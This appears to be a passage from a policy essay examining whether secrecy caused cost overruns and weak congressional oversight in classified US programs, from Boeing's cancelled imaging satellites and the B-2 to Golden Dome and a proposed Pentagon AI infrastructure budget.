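In February 2002 Peter Teets, the NRO's new director, asked a team under Martin Faga, a former director, to review the program. Faga's team briefed congressional staff in April. Kirk McConnell, who worked for the House Intelligence Committee, complained that the government and Boeing had consistently told them the program was on track, and now it appeared to be "years and billions off track". According to Physics Today, a 2002 panel, apparently Faga's, expected the satellites to cost $2 billion to $3 billion more than planned but recommended continuing.

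A task force led by Thomas Young, a former president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, reached a similar conclusion that winter after visiting contractors and interviewing officials in secure rooms. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), called the satellite program "significantly underfunded and technically flawed" and concluded that Boeing could not carry it out as planned. The task force explained that managers with no spare time or money can give up only reliability, and it thought this program had reached that point. It still believed that more money, a new schedule and a review of past tests could save the program.

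This advice was more reasonable than it looks now. The existing satellites were ageing, and the country had no other replacement under way. The billions already spent could not be recovered, so the useful comparison was between the cost of finishing and the cost of starting again with another design. If finishing took only $2 billion to $3 billion more than planned, Boeing's satellites could still have been the cheaper choice.

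But the estimate proved too low. By November 2003 the NRO had budgeted $10.3 billion to develop the satellites under Boeing's contract. Its officials told congressional staff that the money covered "all anticipated needs" and that the new plan should cope with the known risks unless a major technical problem arose. About 18 months later the acting director, Dennis Fitzgerald, who had defended the NRO's reviews against Kohler, reported that the program was still performing poorly on cost and schedule.

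Fitzgerald blamed Boeing for failing to control its suppliers, which did more than half the work. He told the House Intelligence Committee that the company's latest performance would have earned zero percent of its award fee. He put Boeing on a watch list, which barred it from new NRO contracts without special approval. He still advised against canceling the program because he saw "no viable alternatives in the near term".

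Another review panel disagreed. In the summer of 2005 it recommended stopping the optical satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon May Slash Boeing Contract*. John Negroponte, the first Director of National Intelligence, cancelled them that September. Lockheed received a contract for another satellite of the older type.

#### What happened to the radar satellites

Boeing kept the radar work. It struggled with these satellites too but delivered them, and four were in orbit by early 2016. The Lexington Institute's *NRO Lauds Boeing Performance On Radar Spysat* reports that the agency praised the company's work. The institute takes money from defence contractors, so its report is much weaker evidence of Boeing's performance than the satellites in orbit.

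Boeing built the radar satellites for the same secret agency, under the same contract and after the same low bid, so those conditions were not enough to make a satellite fail. The biggest known difference is that the radar satellites were a smaller and simpler job, which supports Lewis's view that the optical satellites were too ambitious.

### What the published losses count

Most published figures combine money lost on the optical satellites with money for equipment that worked. SpaceWar's *Defense Focus Spy sat lessons Part 3* puts the cost of the collapse at $4 billion or more. The Center for Public Integrity reports a bill of nearly $10 billion for a satellite project that should have cost $5 billion to $7 billion, part of a $25 billion program. Lewis makes clear in *FIA joins Misty on SpySat Budget Scaffold* that the $25 billion was a forecast of spending over the following decade.

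| Published figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $4 billion | SpaceWar | Cost of the program's collapse |
| About $4 billion | Los Angeles Times | Overruns up to September 2005, as industry analysts estimated them |
| Nearly $10 billion | Center for Public Integrity | Total bill for the satellite project |
| Over $10 billion | Los Angeles Times | Money spent since 1999, including the overruns |
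| Over $10 billion | SpaceNews | Estimated total cost, up from $6 billion |
| $10.3 billion | National Reconnaissance Office | Planned development budget for Boeing's satellites through 2009 |
| $25 billion | Center for Public Integrity | Forecast for the wider program |

The $4 billion overrun is probably the difference between the original $6 billion estimate and the later $10 billion. The government's loss is instead everything it spent on the cancelled satellites, minus the value of whatever it could reuse.

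The NRO's own figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. Its 2003 plan put about $8.5 billion of the contract's development money in the fiscal years up to September 2005, when the cancellation came. The optical satellites made up most of the work. If they also took more than half of the money, and spending followed the plan, the government lost between $4.2 billion and about $8.5 billion on them. The low end is close to the "at least $4 billion" reported in the press.

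The claim that the government had already spent over $10 billion is also plausible, if that figure includes the ground stations. In its 2004 budget request, the NRO asked for $2.28 billion for the program, including $1.786 billion, or about 78 percent, for Boeing's satellites. If that share was typical, $8.5 billion for the satellites implies a total of about $10.9 billion. Some of that money paid for the radar satellites and other equipment that the NRO went on to use.

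### Munson's diagnosis

Alden Munson, the intelligence acquisition chief, gave the best-known official explanation of the failure in 2008. He blamed Boeing's low bid and the government for giving up its management role, but he was just as critical of the decision to hold a competition, because he thought there had not been two fully qualified competitors. He could not understand how officials had accepted an estimate that was "three or four times too small to do the job", SpaceNews reported.

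The Young task force had already described how such a gap can arise. Suppose a satellite program has an 80 percent chance of costing no more than $5 billion. By the task force's rule of thumb, it has only an even chance of costing less than $3.75 billion, and a 20 percent chance of costing less than $2.5 billion. Competing contractors tend to bid near the $2.5 billion, because a higher price would lose. If the government then adopts the winning bid as its budget, the program will probably need twice as much:

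5 ÷ 2.5 = 2

The task force found that most space programs could expect costs to grow 50 to 100 percent after the government signed the contract. Munson's multiple of three or four is larger, possibly because he included work that officials added later or the full cost of finishing satellites that the government cancelled.

Someone at the NRO could probably estimate the cost of a satellite. According to the Austin panel, the agency's cost analysts had typically come within 15 percent of the final cost of past programs, and within 22 percent for four large new developments. Congressional staff distrusted these figures, and one compared them to hocus-pocus. But even an error several times larger would not explain a price three or four times too low. More likely, officials preferred Boeing's figure to their own analysts', or did not update the analysts' figure when they gave the program more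 to do.

Munson wanted more stable requirements, although he thought freezing them was impractical in intelligence work. But in 2011 he told Breaking Defense that stable requirements, better engineering and steady funding were mostly "eye wash", and that the NRO had improved because the Director of National Intelligence's office enforced discipline. He had worked in that office, so he was partly crediting his own work. Still, Carlson reported the same year that all of the NRO's major programs were within cost and on schedule after several years of closer supervision. If that is right, oversight had helped.

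### Which of these causes involved secrecy

Munson did not mention secrecy as a cause. Contractors also bid low on unclassified programs, the Pentagon tried acquisition reform across all its programs, and Honeywell's chips would have been late for an unclassified program too. Secrecy may have made Boeing's price harder to challenge, because outside engineers could not compare it with the cost of Lockheed's earlier satellites. But the NRO had those costs and its own realistic estimate, so the people who accepted the price had the facts they needed to judge it.

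Secrecy did cause some of the extra cost. Some of the demands on the satellites came from people inside the program's compartments, and auditors for the Senate Intelligence Committee found that these demands "drove unnecessary design changes and cost without benefit". Inspectors general had investigated the compartments in the summer of 2002 and found major design changes without clear contract documents recording them. An engineer outside a compartment could hardly question a change without knowing the reason for it.

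Additions up to April 2002 came to $900 million. Even if all of them came from inside a compartment, which is unlikely, they would account for less than a quarter of a $4 billion overrun. The true share might be higher if small changes forced expensive redesigns elsewhere, and the $900 million leaves out changes after that date.

Secrecy also hid the trouble from people with a right to know about it. The inspectors general found that the program office often classified its slides for Congress and other overseers at a lower level than the problems themselves. Officials may have explained the problems aloud, but they kept no record, so the inspectors could not tell. In response, the NRO ordered its staff to brief overseers at the correct level and planned independent reviews of every program so that security would not interfere with good management.

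Some of the silence had causes other than secrecy. Boeing had its fee to protect, and the Senate auditors found that it had not reported overruns promptly. The auditors also criticised the staff who coordinated the intelligence agencies for not taking an active part in oversight, although these staff could have asked for access.

By the spring of 2002, secrecy no longer kept decision-makers from knowing that the program was in serious trouble. The NRO's budget for Boeing's contract was $3.1 billion for the years up to September 2002 and $5.3 billion for the next three. At least 60 percent of the money therefore came after Faga's warning, and the officials who chose to spend it knew about the overrun. An earlier warning might have saved part of the first $3.1 billion, and perhaps more if it had come before the country depended on Boeing for its next satellites.

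The optical satellites would probably have failed in an open program too, because the telescope was too ambitious for the price and for Boeing's experience. Secrecy made the failure somewhat more expensive and may have delayed its discovery by a year or two.

### Open programs that failed in similar ways

SBIRS High was to replace the satellites that detect missile launches by their heat. In 1996 the government estimated that it would cost $3.2 billion. When the government compared bids, it judged the most probable cost to be $2.4 billion, but the winning contractor bid $1.6 billion. The government awarded the contract at $2.1 billion, and by March 2002 the program office expected to pay $6.2 billion.

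Lockheed, which lost the imaging contract to Boeing, had similar trouble with SBIRS High. The Young task force called that program "a case study for how not to execute a space program". Lockheed was too optimistic, and the government had given it control over what the satellites had to do. The program had 18 key performance requirements, though the task force thought more than four or five left a manager too little freedom. It had gone through four government managers and four industry managers. Its software tests were as unrealistic as Boeing's plans for testing the imaging satellites.

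The task force identified five main causes of overruns across secret and open space programs, and secrecy was not among them. This is strong evidence because the members could compare the two kinds of program directly. However, the programs were not a random sample, since officials had asked the task force to examine three that were already causing concern. Several members had also spent their careers in the secret space business and may have taken its rules for granted.

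SBIRS High continued to have problems even though they were public. Its cost repeatedly exceeded the limits in the Nunn-McCurdy law, under which the Pentagon must justify or cancel a program whose cost has risen by 25 percent. In 2003 GAO warned of a "substantial risk" of further increases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Space* (2007), Congress kept funding high because it considered the program important, while the Air Force cut its plan from five main satellites to at most three. The first reached orbit in 2011. Legislators made much the same choice about this public program as about the secret imaging satellites because, in both cases, they did not want to lose the service.

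The Army's Future Combat Systems, an unclassified program, was a larger failure. The Army planned a family of light armoured vehicles, drones and sensors joined by one network. When development began in 2003, it put Boeing and a partner company in charge of coordinating the project and choosing many of the suppliers, much as the NRO had handed its engineering to Boeing. The estimated cost rose from about $92 billion to about $160 billion. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, after the Army had spent about $18 billion.

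The network depended on several other inventions, including new communications satellites. The Congressional Research Service notes that legislators ordered the Air Force to explain how a less capable first batch of those satellites would affect the Army's project. People can put this kind of question on the record when programs are open, because those who run one project can read about another. But Gates still cancelled the Army's vehicles and the communications satellites at the same time.

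The government canceled both the Army's vehicles and Boeing's optical satellites about six years after development began. Two cases are too few to establish whether governments end open failures faster than secret ones, but these give no sign that they do. Both open programs also suffered from low estimates, unproven technology and too much reliance on a contractor. Since these faults were so common without secrecy, finding them in the imaging satellites does not show that secrecy caused them.

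### Why nobody has a reliable failure rate

Secrecy could still make such failures more frequent, but outsiders cannot count how many secret programs there were or how many failed. By law, the Pentagon's regular public reports on the cost of major weapons leave out highly sensitive classified programs. The Congressional Research Service warns that the Pentagon's published figures for space spending also sometimes omit secret programs, and that the Pentagon sometimes changes past figures without explanation.

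Some failed programs have never been publicly named. In 2008, senior officials took away the NRO's power to decide whether one of its programs could move to the next stage of development. *NRO loses decision powers on hush hush program* (2008) confirmed the decision but could not identify the program. Outsiders know about the rising cost of Misty, a stealth satellite, only because unnamed sources spoke to reporters.

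Other programs disappear from the public figures partway through. In its open budgets for 2006 and 2007, the Air Force requested more than $200 million a year for Space Radar, a plan to track moving vehicles from orbit. The government then moved the program into secret accounts and scrapped it in 2008. Nextgov's *NRO cancels contracts for proposed space radar project* (2008) reported that the decision might free money for other uses but could not give the amount. A study of open budgets would include the program's hopeful early years but miss its end.

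Secrecy also hides successes. Officials have little reason to announce a secret satellite that arrives on time, and the NRO often waits decades to declassify one. Suppose the government runs 100 secret programs and 20 fail. If reporters learn of 10 failures and officials announce 10 successes, the failure rate appears to be 50 percent. If reporters learn of only 2 failures and officials announce 18 successes, it appears to be 10 percent.

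Officials occasionally publish their own rates. In 2011 Munson cited a yearly report to Congress on about 50 large intelligence purchases, of which only 10 percent had cost or schedule problems, none of them serious. This may reflect a real improvement. But such reports usually compare a program with its current plan, and a manager can bring a failing program back within its plan by raising the budget. In November 2003, less than two years before the cancellation, Boeing's satellites had a new budget that officials said would cover everything, so the program might have looked healthy in such a report.

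Congress has also lacked an agreed measure. SpaceNews reported in 2006 that the rising cost of Boeing's satellites had triggered a report under the Nunn-McCurdy law. But the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Challenges and Recommendations for United States Overhead Architecture* (2008) still urged officials to work out a similar threshold for major intelligence purchases. Legislators had evidently not been receiving such warnings routinely.

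### What records would settle the question

A fair comparison would start with every large program, open or secret, that the government approved in a given period, including those it later cancelled. For each one, analysts would need the initial independent cost estimate, the contract price and the final cost, with any later additions listed separately. They would also need to know how many firms competed and how much of the technology already worked, since secret programs may fail more often simply because they are harder to carry out.

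Much of this information exists. By 2003 the NRO's cost analysts had a database of more than 30 programs from their own agency, the Pentagon and NASA. The House committee wanted officials to check how accurate the intelligence agencies' independent estimates had been. Analysts with the right access could do the same check for both open and secret programs and publish only the average overrun and failure rate for each group, which would reveal little about any particular satellite.

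Even with complete records, analysts might not be able to detect a modest effect of secrecy on failure rates. If 20 percent of open programs and 30 percent of secret ones failed, they would need about 290 programs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The Moynihan Commission counted only about 150 special access programs at the Pentagon in the mid-1990s, and many would have been too small or too unusual to include. But if secrecy raised the failure rate from 20 to 50 percent, about 40 programs of each kind would be enough.

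Dates might be more useful than counts of failures. For each overrun, investigators could record when someone first made a credible forecast of it, when an official with the power to cancel the program saw that forecast, and how much money the program spent in between. If the delay was usually longer in secret programs because of access rules, critics of secrecy would have a much stronger case and an estimate of what secrecy cost. Investigators can't make that calculation for Boeing's satellites because written records of the early briefings are lacking.

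## Is oversight by a few cleared legislators enough?

Congress has to vote on secret programs every year, long before anyone could compile failure rates for them. For the most sensitive programs, it relies on a few committee leaders and their aides. Defenders see this as ordinary representation, since voters already leave it to legislators to read the documents and decide. A committee chair who knows what a satellite costs can cut its budget without telling a rival government what it does. Each extra person with access adds to the risk of a leak, and many would have too little time or expertise to improve the decision.

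Critics doubt that cleared members can do much with what they learn. If a senator thinks the cost estimate for an unclassified aircraft program is far too low, she can quote a rival manufacturer or a GAO study to her colleagues before they vote. On a secret program, she may have no rival to consult and little help from staff, and she has to ask her colleagues to vote against something she cannot describe.

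Oversight by a few cleared legislators is most likely to be enough when they agree, because committee leaders can then cut a program's money without winning a public argument. It is less likely to be enough when they disagree, or when officials withhold facts from them as well as from the public.

### The B-2's price becomes public

In the early 1980s only eight members of Congress knew about the government's stealth programs, according to Collier. They came from the armed services committees and the subcommittees that handle defence spending. Weiner's lower figure of four counted those who knew the B-2's planned cost. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had revealed in 1980 that the United States was developing stealth aircraft, but his successor, Caspar Weinberger, refused to release the bomber's price. Senator John Glenn, a former military pilot and astronaut, warned Weinberger that this was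 "eroding congressional support for the program".

In 1986 Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and Bill Dickinson, its senior Republican, wrote to Weinberger on the committee's behalf. They accepted that some programs had to be secret but asked him to publish "the most basic numbers" for the bomber and for a new cruise missile. Weinberger released some figures because he expected to have to do so eventually. The Pentagon gave a total of $36.6 billion for 132 bombers, or about $277 million each. It used 1981 prices, which made the total look much smaller than the sum Congress would have to appropriate.

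Congress then used its defence authorization act for 1988 and 1989 to order the Secretary of Defense to release some information about the bomber, while keeping some of its features secret. Northrop and the Air Force showed the aircraft to the public in November 1988. The next year the Air Force estimated the full cost at $70.2 billion, or about $532 million per aircraft, but Aspin thought each one would cost more than $1 billion.

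Committee leaders from both parties used their position to get the figures released, which gives defenders of small-group oversight some support. But the leaders did so because they thought a small group was not enough. Glenn's warning also suggests that secrecy can hurt a program its managers want to protect, if legislators stop trusting what they cannot check.

The planned fleet then shrank quickly. In April 1990 Cheney cut it from 132 aircraft to 75, and in January 1992 President George H. W. Bush stopped it at 20. Those 20 cost $44.7 billion, so cancelling the other 112 saved about $25.5 billion (in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation):

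70.2 − 44.7 = 25.5

25.5 ÷ 112 = 0.228

Each cancelled bomber therefore saved about $228 million, roughly a tenth of the average cost of those the Air Force bought. Most of the cost of designing the aircraft and equipping the factories did not depend on how many Northrop built. The famous price of more than $2 billion per bomber comes mainly from dividing that cost among 20 aircraft instead of 132.

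The end of the Cold War probably explains most of the cut in the B-2 fleet. The Pentagon had published a price in 1986, and the planned fleet stayed at 132 for almost four more years. Cheney reduced it in a 1990 review, five months after the Berlin Wall fell, and Bush reduced it again a month after the Soviet Union dissolved. In his review, Cheney cut the planned purchase of the B-2 by 43 percent and that of the A-12, whose costs the Navy was still keeping secret, by 28 percent. Public argument about the B-2's price may explain part of the difference, but so may its mission, since the Air Force had designed it to attack the Soviet Union.

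Disclosure let legislators outside the original eight weigh the bomber against other uses for the money. Knowing a bomber's cost does not help anyone find it on radar, and disclosure did no obvious harm to the aircraft, which flew its first combat missions over Yugoslavia in 1999 without a loss.

### Misty's critics in the Senate

By 2005 the estimated cost of the next generation of Misty, the NRO's stealth satellites, had nearly doubled to $9.5 billion. That figure comes from unnamed sources in a Washington Post article by Walter Pincus, which Lewis quotes, and the government has not confirmed it. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee objected in closed sessions to the rising cost. They also argued that the satellites would be little use against terrorist networks, which cannot track satellites. The committee tried to end the program, but the House Intelligence Committee and the appropriations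 committees of both chambers supported it.

These senators had access to the program and formal authority over it, and they lost because other cleared legislators disagreed with them. Committees overrule each other on open programs too, but the losers there can take their case to the full chamber and the press. The Senate committee's members could hardly do so without revealing a secret. In 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly attacked a program as "totally unjustified and very wasteful and dangerous to national security", but he could not name it. Even Lewis, a specialist, at first wrongly suspected that he meant the Future Imagery Architecture, and ordinary voters had no way to judge whether Rockefeller was right.

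Outsiders could have contributed to the debate. Amateur observers had spotted the first two Misty satellites and published their orbits online, which suggested that the stealth did not work very well. Misty's supporters may have had a good answer, perhaps that the new satellites would be harder to see, but secrecy prevented them, too, from arguing their case in public.

Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, ended the program in June 2007. *Spy Director Ends Program on Satellites* (Mazzetti, 2007) cites officials who said he had decided it was not worth the cost. At a conference that week, McConnell said he had scrapped a large program and joked that it was a way to flex his bureaucratic clout, but he gave no details. The case for stealth had arguably grown stronger by then, because China had destroyed a satellite with a missile in January.

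McConnell made his decision about two and a half years after Rockefeller's protest. No public record shows how much the government spent on Misty in that time, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost of overruling the Senate committee. His decision does not prove that the senators were right in 2004, because he had later information about both the price and the threat. But Misty is a clear case of legislators who knew enough to object but could not use public opinion to win the argument.

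### What happened to Trailblazer's critics

Overseers in Congress also depend on people inside a program to tell them when something is wrong. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began Trailblazer around 2000 to find useful intelligence in the growing volume of internet and mobile phone traffic. A small team at the agency had already built a cheaper system called ThinThread. The team thought the NSA was wrong to set ThinThread aside for an expensive project that contractors had yet to design.

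They had an ally in Congress, Diane Roark, who monitored the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee. She was the kind of expert, cleared overseer the defenders' argument relies on, but she pressed for ThinThread and failed. In 2000, some employees contradicted the agency's position in a meeting with congressional overseers, and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, warned the staff that he would not tolerate it.

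In September 2002 Roark, by then retired, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about waste at the NSA. Three former NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, joined her complaint. Thomas Drake, a senior official who still worked at the agency, gave the investigators information. A month after the complaint, the NSA awarded the contractor SAIC a $280 million contract for Trailblazer. A quick response from the inspector general could therefore have saved much of the money.

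The inspector general's audit, finished in December 2004 after more than two years, supported much of the complaint. It concluded that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently and might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost significantly more. But the audit was secret, and the Pentagon did not release even a heavily censored copy until 2011. In 2005 Hayden told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Trailblazer's costs had exceeded expectations by hundreds of millions of dollars. The NSA abandoned the program the following year. The Baltimore Sun put the total spent at $1.2 billion, which outsiders cannot check because the agency's budget is secret.

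Hayden later defended his choice, writing that parts of ThinThread were elegant but that his technical experts did not think it could handle the volume of data the NSA collected. Agency lawyers had also worried about how it would treat Americans' communications. On Trailblazer, he told senators that companies had done well when the NSA asked for something close to their existing products, but were no better than the agency at inventing something new. The evidence that Trailblazer wasted money is therefore good, but it is less certain that ThinThread would have worked.

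In July 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of Roark, Binney, Wiebe and Loomis to find out who had told the New York Times about a separate secret program that monitored communications without warrants. Prosecutors never charged any of the four. In November agents searched the home of Drake, who had given a Baltimore Sun reporter what he said was unclassified information about mismanagement at the NSA. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents.

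In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten charges, saying the judge's rulings would have forced them to reveal sensitive information about NSA technology. Drake, who had by then lost his career in intelligence, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding his authorised use of a government computer and received a year of probation and 240 hours of community service. The judge criticised the government for taking so long to charge him after the search.

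The searches arose from a leak inquiry, so they do not prove that the government was punishing people for the complaint. Drake had also gone outside official channels by talking to a reporter. But an NSA employee who saw waste a few years later would have noticed that four people who used the approved procedure had their homes searched, and that the audit they prompted did not stop the program for more than a year. If such employees keep quiet, cleared legislators hear mainly from managers.

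### Golden Dome's missing budget details

Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States, poses a different oversight problem because its existence and overall budget are public. President Trump ordered the project on 27 January 2025. In May he said it would cost $175 billion, take three years and stop close to 100 percent of missiles. The Pentagon kept most other details secret. It also forbade its officials to talk about the program that year, as Novelly (2026) recalls in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*.

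Congress funded Golden Dome before it had seen a plan for the money. In July 2025 it approved nearly $25 billion through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority and bypasses the yearly appropriations bills. The law divided the money into broad categories, such as $7.2 billion for "space-based sensors". Congress ordered the Pentagon to submit a detailed spending plan, but in December members of both parties were still waiting for it, according to Roll Call's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes* (2025).

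Legislators with access to secret briefings gave very different accounts of how much they had learned. Senator Deb Fischer, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee on missile defence, was "comfortable with the information" she had received. Angus King, its senior minority member, said he did not know what technology the Pentagon would use, what it would cost or which parts of the country it would protect. An aide to the House Armed Services Committee said that legislators "have zero on the cost". The split mostly followed party lines, although Republican-led committees had also complained in their reports. Because the briefings were secret, the public could not judge whether Fischer or King had the more reasonable expectations.

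The Pentagon said it was protecting the program from adversaries who wanted to exploit its breakthroughs. That was hard to reconcile with its own contract notices, one of which, published in December, gave figures for the speed of the space-based interceptors and the altitude at which they would have to hit a missile. An enemy engineer would probably learn more from those numbers than from a table of costs.

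#### What appropriators asked for

In January 2026, in the explanation published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, the defence appropriators of both chambers objected to the Pentagon's decision not to provide "complete budgetary details and justification" for $23 billion of the reconciliation money. They lacked a deployment schedule, measures of cost and performance, and a final design. As a result, they wrote, they had been unable to assess the funding of particular parts of the program or oversee its plans for the year.

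Elaine McCusker of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Federal News Network that it was neither unusual nor surprising for legislators to want complete budget information on such a complex program (*Golden Dome got $23 billion, but lawmakers still don’t know how*, 2026). That is a fair point about the request, but appropriators do not often write that they could not do their job, and these appropriators supported the program's goals.

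Legislators ordered the Pentagon to send a spending plan within 60 days, a deadline that Bloomberg's *Pentagon Needs Better Answers on Its ‘Golden Dome’* (2026) put at early April. The plan had to list spending by budget line for fiscal years 2025 to 2027. They also wanted quarterly updates and, from the 2028 budget onwards, a separate volume on Golden Dome with a schedule of tests. The Pentagon could put secrets in an annex, but the reports had to be unclassified. That requirement may prove the most useful, because it would let outside experts help committee staff, who have little time.

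#### What officials have disclosed since

Officials have released more since January, but mostly totals. The 2027 budget documents show that the Pentagon planned to commit nearly $20.5 billion to Golden Dome in fiscal 2026 and wanted another $17.5 billion for 2027, according to Federal News Network's *White House seeks $17.5 billion for Golden Dome* (2026). At the Senate Armed Services Committee's 27 April hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, testified that officials had approved the entire design. He put its cost at $183 billion, but the two amounts he listed, $175 billion and $10 billion, add up to $185 billion, the figure he has used elsewhere. He had discussed more with Fischer in secret meetings but would not publicly describe the interceptors or say how many there would be.

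At the same hearing, King compared Golden Dome with a program whose cost is public. The Army expects to spend about $3.5 billion on defending the island of Guam, so $175 billion would pay for 50 such defences. King asked how that amount could protect the whole country. Guetlein compared Guam to a single jewel that needs its own guards, and the country to a museum that guards can protect from its perimeter. Independent engineers can dispute that comparison because he made it publicly, but they need the number of interceptors to calculate whether a perimeter defence would work.

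The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, had the same difficulty. In May it estimated that a shield satisfying Trump's order would cost up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein objected that he was not building that shield. In August David Mosher, who runs the CBO's national security work, replied that his office had repeatedly asked for briefings and received none. "I know nothing about what they're actually building," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). He acknowledged that a briefing would probably not have changed the estimate, because the CBO's task was to estimate the cost of the President's order.

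The two figures differ partly because they cover different periods. Guetlein's $185 billion pays for about a decade of building, while the CBO included 20 years of building and operation. But if the Pentagon spent at Guetlein's rate for 20 years, the total would be about $370 billion, less than a third of the CBO's estimate. The CBO concluded that the Pentagon must be planning a more limited shield, expecting other parts of the defence budget to pay for some of it, or both. Legislators need to know which, because a smaller shield would not do what Trump promised, and money from other accounts would push the cost above $185 billion.

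A group of House members and senators made a similar point in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In the copy from Rep. Garamendi's office, they accepted that the Pentagon might withhold design details, but not "the entire system architecture that you expect Congress to approve and fund". Guetlein had said that he released little because the threat from foreign intelligence was so high. In the letter, which Rep. Beyer's office also published as *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on the Golden Dome Program*, the lawmakers asked Hegseth to provide, by 30 June, the number and types of missiles the shield should stop and its 20-year cost.

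By November, the Senate Appropriations Committee saw "modest improvement" in how promptly the administration sent details of its overall budget. For Golden Dome, the committee still wanted an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law and an updated estimate from Guetlein with the 2028 request. The program office had given the committee cost figures, but the committee noted that they differed widely from the CBO's, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Nearly two years after Trump's order, Congress still had no independent estimate of the system the Pentagon was actually building.

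#### How the money avoided the usual review

Secrecy is only part of the reason oversight of Golden Dome is limited. For 2027 the administration requested $398 million for the program through the ordinary budget and $17.1 billion through reconciliation. At the April hearing King called the reconciliation money a "slush fund" that escaped normal oversight. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's head of space policy, answered that it allowed faster work and more flexibility as technology changed. King replied that the same could be said of any large weapons program. An unclassified program funded this way would also have avoided much of the appropriators' usual review.

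The appropriators can withhold the money. The House's bill for 2027 provides the $398 million and leaves out the rest, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary*. The Senate's bill adds $9.4 billion, but through ordinary accounts that the committees can examine line by line. The pressure seems to have had some effect on the program's leaders. In August Guetlein warned that the program was at risk unless Congress agreed on its funding, and acknowledged that the Pentagon's budgeting methods were a main cause of the problem.

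This is good evidence that legislators can control a program without publishing its secrets, but their power is mostly over money they have not yet provided. In November Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said she was not concerned about a delay to the 2027 budget, because Congress had provided so much for 2026 and her office had already committed all of it. Neither the independent estimate nor the first separate budget volume can arrive in time to influence the contracts that money is committed to.

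## Do these lessons apply to a secret AI megaproject?

For 2027, the Pentagon wants Congress to provide $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", mainly data centres and computer chips, through budget reconciliation, the same route as most of Golden Dome's funding. That is slightly more than the government spent on all 20 B-2 bombers, before adjusting for inflation. The total is public, and the budget documents do not show that the government is also running a secret project to build advanced AI. But the military keeps some of its AI work secret, and several people have proposed a much larger government project. The record of secret aircraft and satellites is a good guide to such a project only if the project would fail for similar reasons.

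### What the government has disclosed

The *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) covers the $46 billion in one paragraph. The money would replace scattered clusters of chips with government-owned data centres in the United States and abroad, some capacity that contractors own and run, and portable computing units. The paragraph doesn't give the number of sites or chips, though the document does give a quantity for a much smaller purchase, five fireboats for $273 million. Another $2.4 billion, about what the government lost on the A-12, is for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The only public explanation is that this money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and that the details are classified.

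According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the Pentagon plans to spend $29.5 billion on an "AI Arsenal", which appears to be part of the same plan. The Pentagon would build hardened data centres at several sites at once, all secure enough for compartmented work, and fill them with a first set of chips. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes a budget line for buying equipment that had no money in 2025 or 2026 and has none in the ordinary 2027 budget.

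Congress has shown little support for this way of paying. By August, three of the four defence committees had drafted bills, and none addressed the $350 billion the Pentagon wants through reconciliation, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). House appropriators called the split request "risky and uncoordinated", the law firm Steptoe (2026) reported. Two senior Republican Senate appropriators opposed another reconciliation bill, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026).

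The Senate's appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into their ordinary bill, which they summarise in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Most of it went to long-term missile contracts ($40.6 billion), Golden Dome ($9.4 billion) and the F-35 fighter ($5.7 billion). In billions of dollars, that leaves:

69 − 40.6 − 9.4 − 5.7 = 13.3

The bill therefore cannot have moved more than about $13 billion of the AI infrastructure money, and it may have moved none.

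#### Maven and the contracts with AI companies

The Pentagon founded Project Maven, its best-known AI program, in 2017 to bring the technology to troops. Maven began in secret as a way to analyse drone footage, and the Pentagon has gradually acknowledged more of it. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

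Palantir's contract for the Maven software was worth up to $480 million in May 2024. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, and in March 2026 it made Maven a formal program with its own place in the budget, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Officials said they raised the limit to meet expected demand, so the increase is not a cost overrun. But for 2027 alone the Pentagon has requested more than $1.5 billion for access to Maven. That exceeds the limit for all five years, so officials will presumably have to raise it again or buy through another contract.

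It has also become harder to find out who is in charge. In September, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's new website listed only two officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who runs Maven. Legislators who want to question a forecast need to know who made it, although none of this hides a cost.

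The military also buys access to AI models that companies have already built. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four companies. In May 2026 it reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their technology on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The military left out Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after a dispute over using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

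#### The Genesis Mission and proposals for a larger project

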